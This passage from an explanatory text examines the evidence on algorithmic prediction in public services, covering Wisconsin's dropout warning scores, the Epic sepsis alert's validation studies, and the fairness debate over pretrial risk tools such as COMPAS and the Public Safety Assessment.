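If the model explains 1% of the variation, so that *γ* is 0.1, and the agency can help 1% of people, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10. Expanding access is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as a comparable improvement in prediction. If the agency can help 11% of people, the share that DEWS labelled red, the ratio falls to about 0.9 and the two are worth roughly the same. For yes-or-no outcomes such as graduating, the ratio is almost always higher, which favours expanding access.

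This is because the first few places matter most when help is scarce. A rough ranking already finds people who would benefit a lot, and many similar people are just below the cut-off.

Perdomo limits the result to interventions that mostly do good, and to agencies that know their costs. The calculation also assumes that the agency predicts benefit directly. DEWS predicted risk, so *γ* can't be inferred from its accuracy. Its scores could have explained much of the variation in graduation but almost none of the variation in how much tutoring helps.

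Because Wisconsin's districts are very unequal, the model of aid by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, described earlier, favours choosing whole districts over individual students. High inequality is also a reason to act sooner. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models an agency that can help people now or wait to learn more about them, and finds that waiting can be a mistake when inequality is high or the budget is large. When a child starts first grade, a state already knows which schools have low graduation rates, years before DEWS could produce a score.

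### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a dropout forecast is supposed to affect the outcome. PBS Wisconsin quoted the DPI's stated aim of predicting the future "in order to change course in the present". Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts.

Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* gives an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. An employment office predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and denies them its best training courses because it considers them a poor investment. Without training they stay unemployed, which makes the predictions look accurate. In Swiss records, workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to benefit most. In a model trained on such records, the results of past decisions appear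 as facts about the workers.

A prediction can also be self-defeating. If a hospital had sent asthma patients home because the pneumonia model described earlier rated them low-risk, more of them would have died and the prediction would have been wrong. Zezulka and Genin point out that this error is at least visible afterwards, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction produces data that seem to confirm it.

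Schools want a red label to lead to help that makes the prediction wrong. Accuracy is therefore an awkward measure of success, because if a warning system worked perfectly, many red-labelled students would graduate. DEWS scores were too low, as they would be if the help worked. But among some white students with scores around 35, 80% graduated, and most of that 45-point gap must be error, because it is far larger than any effect the cut-off analysis supports.

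The labels might also have been self-fulfilling. Students told The Markup that a high-risk label was stigmatizing and discouraging. They were surprised to learn that DEWS existed, so any harm more likely came through teachers who saw the label and expected less of the student. The cut-off analysis makes a large net harm unlikely for students near the threshold, but it can't rule out a small harm or one offset by extra help.

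Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen under each available decision. A counselor would then see a student's chance of graduating with tutoring and without it, instead of a single number that mixes the student's circumstances with the school's past choices. This again requires good estimates of treatment effects.

### What a successful programme adds

Some programmes that use predictions have done better. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which MAAPS, an advising protocol based on student data, raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Perdomo and colleagues summarize two earlier trials of school warning systems, which had less encouraging results.

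| Setting | What students or schools received | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State University | A data-driven advising protocol | Randomized, six years | Graduation up 7 points |
| 73 schools in three Midwestern states | A warning system with a procedure for choosing and monitoring support | Randomized, one year | Slightly less chronic absence; no effect on suspensions or low grades |
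| 41 schools | A warning system for ninth grade | Randomized, two years | Similar to the Midwestern trial |
| Wisconsin | A red label instead of a yellow one | Comparison at a cut-off | Graduation up 4.8 points, but possibly no effect |

The university trial tested predictions together with advisers who followed a set procedure, so the 7 points are the combined effect of both. The advising might have worked as well if the university had chosen whom to contact from a list of failed courses, or at random. To measure how much the predictions added, a university would need a third group of students who received the same advising without predictions.

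Having a procedure doesn't seem to be enough. AIR's *High School EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2024) describes the process behind the Midwestern trial: staff identify students who are off track, match them with support, and monitor whether the support works. Schools in that trial had great difficulty carrying it out. One year was also too short to measure graduation, so a benefit could have appeared later. The contrast with Georgia State might therefore reflect the advisers' time, the longer follow-up, or the difference between school and university.

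Some evidence from Montana suggests that follow-through matters. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) studied a voluntary state system that calculated risk without using race or income. After adjusting for differences between students and schools, it found that students with a risk score were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than those without. Merely adopting the system had no clear association with a school's graduation rate, but schools that updated their data several times a year had slightly higher rates.

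These figures don't establish cause, as Clausen and colleagues acknowledge, because schools decided whether to join and which students to score. Keen schools may have done better anyway. Clausen also works for the agency that built the system. The team's survey of users suggests that warnings can easily go unused. In 39% of the schools, staff used no data at all when deciding how to help students, though only about 35 people responded.

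Wisconsin gave schools a score and advice on how to read it, but struggling districts never received the grants. In a letter to districts, Wisconsin DPI said it would pause DEWS and withdraw the data starting October 12, 2023, and told schools to rely on local data instead. Wisconsin DPI's *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026) reports that the state's graduation rate reached a record in 2024–25. Students who graduated on time that year were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when DEWS was still running, so the record isn't evidence that schools were better off without the scores.

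## A sepsis alert that did worse in hospitals than its maker reported

Wisconsin's scores ranked students well, though nobody knows whether they raised graduation rates. Other models rank people well in their developers' tests but much less well elsewhere. One well-documented example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage the organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that about 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to a hospice. Early treatment with antibiotics improves survival, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat are also common in other illnesses.

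Epic Systems makes the software that holds the medical records of 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other data to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

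### An outside test in Michigan

Outside validation means testing a finished model on data from an institution that had no part in developing it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test, which covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre. The model's AUC was 0.63. The researchers set the alert to go off at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

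| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert went off in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

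Jercich quotes Epic's response in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic also said the alert would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

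The first point doesn't explain the poor result. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more cases than the 67% already missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The second point is stronger. The 183 patients had sepsis and did not receive timely antibiotics, so they are the ones an alert could have helped. There were about 38 alerts for each of them, which might be reasonable for catching a deadly illness if the checks are quick and staff keep making them. But an emergency doctor told Scientific American that many sepsis programs produce so many false alerts that staff turn them off without acknowledging them.

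### What counts as sepsis, and from when

Part of the drop in AUC came from a different definition of the target. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and it dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. Hospitals want an alert for the cases that clinicians miss or recognize too late. This is target-construct mismatch, and it would have lowered the model's measured performance even on the same patients.

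A sepsis model's measured accuracy depends a great deal on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits to hospitals in one health system. The definitions yielded 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis, and a later version of Epic's model had AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

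Even a widely accepted definition of sepsis can put its onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. A model can therefore predict hours in advance that a patient will meet the definition and still alert doctors after they would have started treatment.

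### Scores that follow doctors' suspicions

Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures, measure blood lactate, and start antibiotics and fluids. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage. It makes a model look accurate without giving doctors new information.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by evaluating the model again on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. They used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time and varied the cutoff.

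| Scores included | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the definition and before any order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so the 5% precision in the last row is no better than picking patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition. Kamran and colleagues suggest that a federal quality measure, which rewards hospitals for treating sepsis early, makes these early orders more common.

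Some of the drop occurs because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier timing may account for more than half of the drop in Epic's AUC, and the model's reliance on orders probably accounts for much of the rest. The third test may also be too strict, since doctors sometimes order fluids or a lactate test without suspecting sepsis, and a warning after such an order could still be useful.

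### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan test appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company also switched to the Sepsis-3 definition. The new version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own data. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one to give a recall of 60%.

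| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. The new version also seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 with scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with scores from before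 the first lactate order. That drop matters because lactate was the first order in 47% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied.

The new version still has serious weaknesses. It is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The alert caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases there. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

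Wang and colleagues use the 2021 Michigan test as an example of limits to prediction, but those limits can't have been the main cause of the first version's poor results, because the second version did much better on the same patients. The poor results also reflect target-construct mismatch, label leakage and distribution shift, so the categories overlap. A hospital that blamed only the limits to prediction would have had no reason to look for a better model. Some of those limits are probably real, since even the second version was wrong about at least 74% of the patients it flagged in the four-system test.

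### Different patients

Let *X* be the data about a patient and *Y* whether the patient develops sepsis. How often each combination occurs is

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*).

Distribution shift is a change in either P(*X*) or P(*Y* | *X*). A hospital with more cancer patients has a different P(*X*). This does not harm the individual predictions of a model that has learned the true risk for every kind of patient, but real models are less reliable for patients who were rare in the training data. A hospital that treats infections differently may have a different P(*Y* | *X*), meaning that patients with the same data have a different risk. In that case, even a model that was perfect in the old hospital gives wrong predictions.

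As in the college example, precision falls with the base rate if the recall and false positive rate stay the same. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the first Michigan test, *r* was 33%, *f* was 17% and *b* was 6.6%. Out of 10,000 patients, the alert would flag 218 of the 660 with sepsis and 1,588 of the others, for a precision of 12%. At a second hospital with the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 2%, it would flag 66 of the 200 patients with sepsis and 1,666 of the others. Its precision would be under 4%, and staff would have to check 26 flagged patients, rather than eight, to find one case.

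The recall and false positive rate often change from one hospital to another because patients with sepsis, or patients without it, look different there. MetroHealth had the lowest base rate of the four health systems but a higher precision than Michigan, because its false positive rate was only 4%. With Michigan's false positive rate of 17%, MetroHealth's precision would have been about 6% instead of 20%. MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. The Michigan site is a specialist centre that treats more complicated illnesses, and a very ill patient without sepsis can look much like one with it. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common.

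A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's results or copy its threshold. An alert threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory but would have caught fewer at Michigan, where the threshold had to be 14 to catch 60%. Courts face a similar problem when they use a risk tool far from where its developers built it.

### Records shaped by treatment

The pneumonia model described earlier rated asthma patients low-risk because they had received intensive care. Suppose that these patients have a 20% chance of dying with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, and that 90% get intensive care. Their death rate in the records is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If 10% of other pneumonia patients die, the model correctly learns that asthma patients die less often. But if a hospital therefore stops giving them intensive care, its use of the model changes P(*Y* | *X*), and their death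 rate rises to 20%.

Validating the model at a second hospital might not reveal this danger. If that hospital also sends asthma patients to intensive care, the model's predictions will match its records. Doctors who know how asthma patients are usually treated could spot the problem if they can see which rules the model has learned.

A sepsis alert can also change the records used to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it may make its own prediction look correct. Early treatment could also prevent organ damage, so the patient never meets the definition and a useful alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version's launch, which makes it less likely that the alert added many sepsis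 cases by prompting orders. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating scores without showing them to clinicians. A hospital can do the same before it switches on an alert.

### Alerts followed by fewer deaths

Some sepsis models have stayed accurate at new hospitals. Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University, did well in a test at community hospitals in Ohio. The test used past records, so it is evidence that the model ranks patients well, but not that using it improves their care.

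Other systems have more direct evidence. COMPOSER, an alert at UC San Diego Health, monitors more than 150 facts about each patient. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports a study of more than 6,200 patients with sepsis in which using COMPOSER was associated with a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of the first version of Epic's model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower once the alert was in use.

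Before-and-after comparisons like these are weak evidence, because staffing, treatment and the mix of patients can change at the same time. An alert can also lower the death rate by adding mild cases to the count. If 20 of 100 recognized patients die, the rate is 20%. If the hospital then recognizes 25 more patients who would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 16%, a fifth lower, even though no more patients were saved. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about the Epic study, which also used billing codes to identify sepsis.

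FDA clearance does not settle the question either, because it doesn't require a trial showing that fewer patients die. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for a sepsis alert from Bayesian Health, dated April 30, 2026, states that the product is "substantially equivalent", meaning comparable to a device already legally on the market. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, the company calls it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before doctors suspect it.

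Stronger evidence comes from a randomized trial of an Epic-based alert that MetroHealth ran in its emergency department, which Healthcare IT News covered in 2021 in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors and nurses, and patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation of Epic's model that found no such improvement. The MetroHealth result may therefore depend on having a pharmacist ready to act, or on patients whose sepsis is easier to detect.

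## Pretrial risk scores in American courts

A court that jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned for the hearing or committed another crime, whereas a hospital eventually learns which patients developed sepsis, whether or not an alert went off. Judges make these decisions soon after an arrest, about people whom the law presumes innocent. They usually choose between releasing the defendant on a promise to return and requiring cash bail, a deposit that the defendant must pay to go free. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), judges ordinarily weigh the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, though some state laws, including New York's, have focused on missed court dates.

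### What the judge receives

The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS, one of the best-known risk tools. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its use in Broward County, Florida. Each defendant awaiting trial got separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

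The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that one question asks whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, and that none asks about race. Northpointe did not publish the calculation, so a defendant could not check how an answer affected the score.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is much simpler. Researchers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and picked the nine factors that predicted best, according to *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), a guide from the PSA's funder, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. R Street (2023), a think tank, lists them: age, whether the current offence is violent, whether other charges are pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed court dates and sentences to incarceration. The PSA gives a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear,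 another for a new arrest, and a flag for people at elevated risk of a new violent arrest.

Each jurisdiction then writes its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail, so two counties can give the same defendant the same scores and opposite recommendations. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), the rules for courts that use the tool, require every report to list the person's result on each factor. This lets a defendant spot a conviction that belongs to someone else, which is harder with COMPAS.

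### Equal precision, unequal false positives

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of 7,214 people in Broward County with their arrest records over the next two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
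| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, or 1 minus recall. Among people who had no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that the scores were equally predictive for both races. ProPublica's own figures largely support this claim. A Black defendant with a medium or high score was slightly more likely to be re-arrested than a white defendant with one, and the scores ranked people about equally well within each race, though not very well. Given two defendants of the same race, COMPAS picked out the one at greater risk only about 62% of the time.

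Both sides had their numbers right. To see how, let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be another name for precision. The model correctly picks a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly picks a share (1 − *p*)FPR. Precision fixes the ratio of wrong picks to correct ones at (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

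Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will be re-arrested. The score correctly flags 325 of them as high risk and wrongly flags 217 of the other 500, a false positive rate of about 43%. In the second group, 300 people will be re-arrested. The score correctly flags 195 of them and wrongly flags 130 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 19%. The rate is lower in the second group because the score wrongly flags fewer people, out of a larger number who will not be re-arrested.

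The same formula reproduces ProPublica's two rates exactly. If the score's precision and false negative rate for Black defendants in Broward County had stayed the same, but their base rate had matched that of white defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27% instead of 45%. So the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

ProPublica's base rates are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, and correcting it lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the precision figures but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity in those rates that made the story famous remains.

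### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to prove that if base rates differ between two groups, a score with equal precision in both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result without a cut-off. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among those who don't. No score can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Nearly meeting them requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

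The theorems assume the recorded outcome is correct. They hold however the predictions are made, so the same conflict arises whether a judge or a computer sorts defendants into risky and safe.

A court can still equalize some of these measures if it lets another differ between the groups. In the example above, it could keep precision at 60% in both groups and lower the first group's false positive rate to 19%. Under the formula, the false negative rate would then be 72% in that group, compared with 35% in the other, so the score would miss nearly three quarters of the people in the first group who go on to be re-arrested.

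People disagree about whether an unequal false positive rate is unjust. Hellman, a legal scholar, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal precision concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness concerns what the judge should do. A false positive can keep a person in jail for weeks. If this happens much more often to people of one race, equal precision does little to make up for it.

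Hedden's *On statistical criteria of algorithmic fairness* (2021) replies with an example about coins. Suppose two rooms hold 80 people each, and everyone has a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. In the first room, 40 people have a 75% coin and 40 have a 25% coin. In the second, 20 have a 75% coin and 60 have a 25% coin. We predict heads for everyone with a 75% coin. On average, 40 people in the first room get tails, and we wrongly predict heads for 10 of them, or 25%. In the second room, 50 people get tails, and we wrongly predict heads for 5 of them, or 10%. The false positive rates differ, although we used all the relevant information and treated everyone with the same coin alike.

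The coin example shows that unequal false positive rates aren't always unfair, but it is weaker as a defence of COMPAS. A coin's chance of landing heads is printed on it and doesn't result from anyone's past treatment, whereas a defendant's score depends on an arrest record and a questionnaire, which can both reflect how police and employers have treated that person.

Others treat the conflict as a trade-off whose harms can be estimated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), used the Broward records to compare rules that detain the same number of people. Equalizing false positive rates required a different threshold for each race, and they estimated that it would raise violent crime by about 7% compared with detaining the people at highest risk. That estimate has every weakness of the arrest data, but it shows that either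 choice harms someone. The victims of the additional crimes may also belong to the group that the lower false positive rate protects.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recommends using fairness measures only as diagnostics. Unequal error rates can alert a court to discrimination somewhere in the system, but developers shouldn't treat equal rates as a requirement. Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Jailing people for crimes they might commit is controversial whatever their race, and if defendants can't challenge their scores, comparing groups won't reveal that problem.

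The diagnostic view fits the mathematics best. A gap in false positive rates could come from different base rates, a worse model for one group or biased records, and each calls for a different response. But a diagnosis is useful only if someone acts on it. Amsterdam later tried to fix such a gap before letting its welfare fraud model affect anyone's benefits, and tested the result in a live pilot.

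### Missing outcomes and recorded arrests

Every figure so far uses recorded outcomes, but courts can observe only how released defendants behave. This is the same selective labels problem the college has, and it makes it hard to compare a model with a judge. When the model would have released someone whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to show which decision was right.

Re-arrest is also an imperfect stand-in for crime. Like Northpointe's guide, ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets. But police never discover some crimes, and they sometimes arrest innocent people.

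Suppose 30% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police arrest half of the offenders in the first and a third in the second. The recorded re-arrest rates are 15% and 10%. A score that predicts these rates perfectly rates the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier, although people in both offend at the same rate. Checking the score against more arrest records would make it appear accurate. The same problem arose with health care costs, where unequal access to care made equally sick patients appear to differ in health.

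Northpointe's base-rate defence works if Black defendants in Broward County did commit more new crimes, and it weakens to the extent that police were more likely to stop or catch them. The arrest data can't separate these two explanations. Police probably have less discretion over serious violence, so violent re-arrest may be a fairer target for prediction, but it is also much rarer and harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged as at risk of committing a violent crime were arrested for one in the next two years.

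### Two facts and a crowd

Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) tested how much COMPAS gains from its long questionnaire. Dressel and Farid fitted a logistic regression to the Broward data with only two features, age and number of previous convictions. The regression was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Neither adding five more features nor using a more flexible type of model improved the accuracy.

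Dressel and Farid also recruited people online, without requiring any expertise, and showed each person short descriptions of 50 defendants that gave age, sex and criminal history but not race. The average participant was right about 62% of the time. Taking a majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant raised accuracy to 67%. The crowd's false positive rate was also higher for Black defendants, as the impossibility theorems would lead us to expect.

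These results are good evidence against paying for a 137-question tool, but weaker evidence that people can replace formulas. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get that feedback. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got similar results under the same conditions. Without the feedback, people did clearly worse than the algorithms, especially when the outcome was rare.

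A simple formula can still fail where conditions differ from those in its training data. Wang and colleagues point to jurisdictions that adopted the PSA although violent re-arrest was more than ten times rarer there than in its training data. As with the sepsis alert, precision falls with the base rate. If a violence flag is right about 11% of the time where 4% of defendants have a violent re-arrest, it would be right about 1% of the time where 0.4% do, assuming its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. The printout looks the same in both places, and a judge who reads the flag as a sign of serious danger will jail many people for almost no gain in safety. A jurisdiction can avoid this by checking its own records first and changing what the flag triggers.

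### The case for prediction in New York

The best argument for pretrial prediction comes from the 2018 bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. Using records of more than 750,000 New York City defendants who came before a judge for a release decision between 2008 and 2013, they trained boosted decision trees to predict failure to appear. The inputs were current charges, criminal history and age, but not race. Because state law required judges to consider only failure to appear, the prediction target was close to what judges were supposed to consider.

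Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the city had released the same number of people but chosen them by predicted risk, failures to appear would have fallen by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have kept failures at the same level and jailed 41.9% fewer people. The researchers use "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, but re-arrests, including those for violent crimes, also fell in their simulations. A version of this release rule could achieve such gains while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants, they found.

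These estimates don't require anyone to weigh crime against time in jail, because each holds one fixed and shows how far the other could fall. Small improvements would matter in a system that makes so many decisions.

To deal with selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on New York's practice of assigning cases to judges almost at random, depending on who is on duty. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Their defendants are similar on average, so the strict judge has in effect taken the lenient judge's 90 and jailed 10 more. The researchers can use the model to jail 10 more as well, choosing the 10 it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. They then compare how often the remaining 80 missed court with how often the strict judge's 80 did. The lenient judge released all 90, so the records include every outcome. The model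 clearly did better than the stricter judges in this comparison.

The headline figures also depend on an assumption about people whom every judge would have jailed but a new rule would release. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed they would behave like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. If judges jailed them because of something the records omit, such as threats made in court, the estimates are too favourable. The researchers repeated the simulation assuming higher risks for jailed defendants, and the gains shrank but did not disappear.

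Later work supports their view of judges. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

The simulation also assumes that the ranking decides who goes free, but in every American court judges see the score and make the decision themselves. It treats jail as fully effective, which is reasonable because a person in jail can't miss court or get arrested on the street. Detention is therefore unusually close to the umbrella decision described earlier, because its immediate effect doesn't need to be estimated. But the simulation leaves out later effects, such as a lost job or a guilty plea entered to get out of jail, which may differ between defendants with the same risk.

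### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in 2011. The Intercept (2020) describes research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared. An evaluation covering only the first year would have overstated the lasting effect.

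As with the sepsis alerts, other changes may explain part of a before-and-after difference. Liu and colleagues point out that courts often adopt risk tools alongside other measures to reduce jail populations. The economist Albright isolated the effect of a risk tool's recommendations by studying a period between 2011 and 2013 when Kentucky's judges kept getting the same predictions but the recommendations attached to them changed. The recommendations by themselves affected bail decisions. Some of a prediction's apparent influence therefore comes from whoever wrote the rule that turns scores into advice.

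*Judging Risk* reports a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected pretrial staff's release recommendations up to 66% of the time.

The cleanest evidence comes from Dane County, which ran the first randomized trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA printout only if the number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

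*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The scores moved judges' decisions modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45% were free to leave without paying when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But among all defendants, 28% committed a new offence before their case ended when the judge had the printout and 27% when the judge did not, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

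Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where failure to appear was only slightly more common at high scores than at low ones. Selective labels may explain part of this small difference, because the comparison includes only people who spent at least a day out of jail, and judges may have detained the riskiest people with high scores.

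Their second explanation is that bail rarely changes what defendants do. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay a small bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions would have had little effect. This is another example of the prediction-intervention gap, and it helps to reconcile the trial with the New York study, which simulated jail instead of bail.

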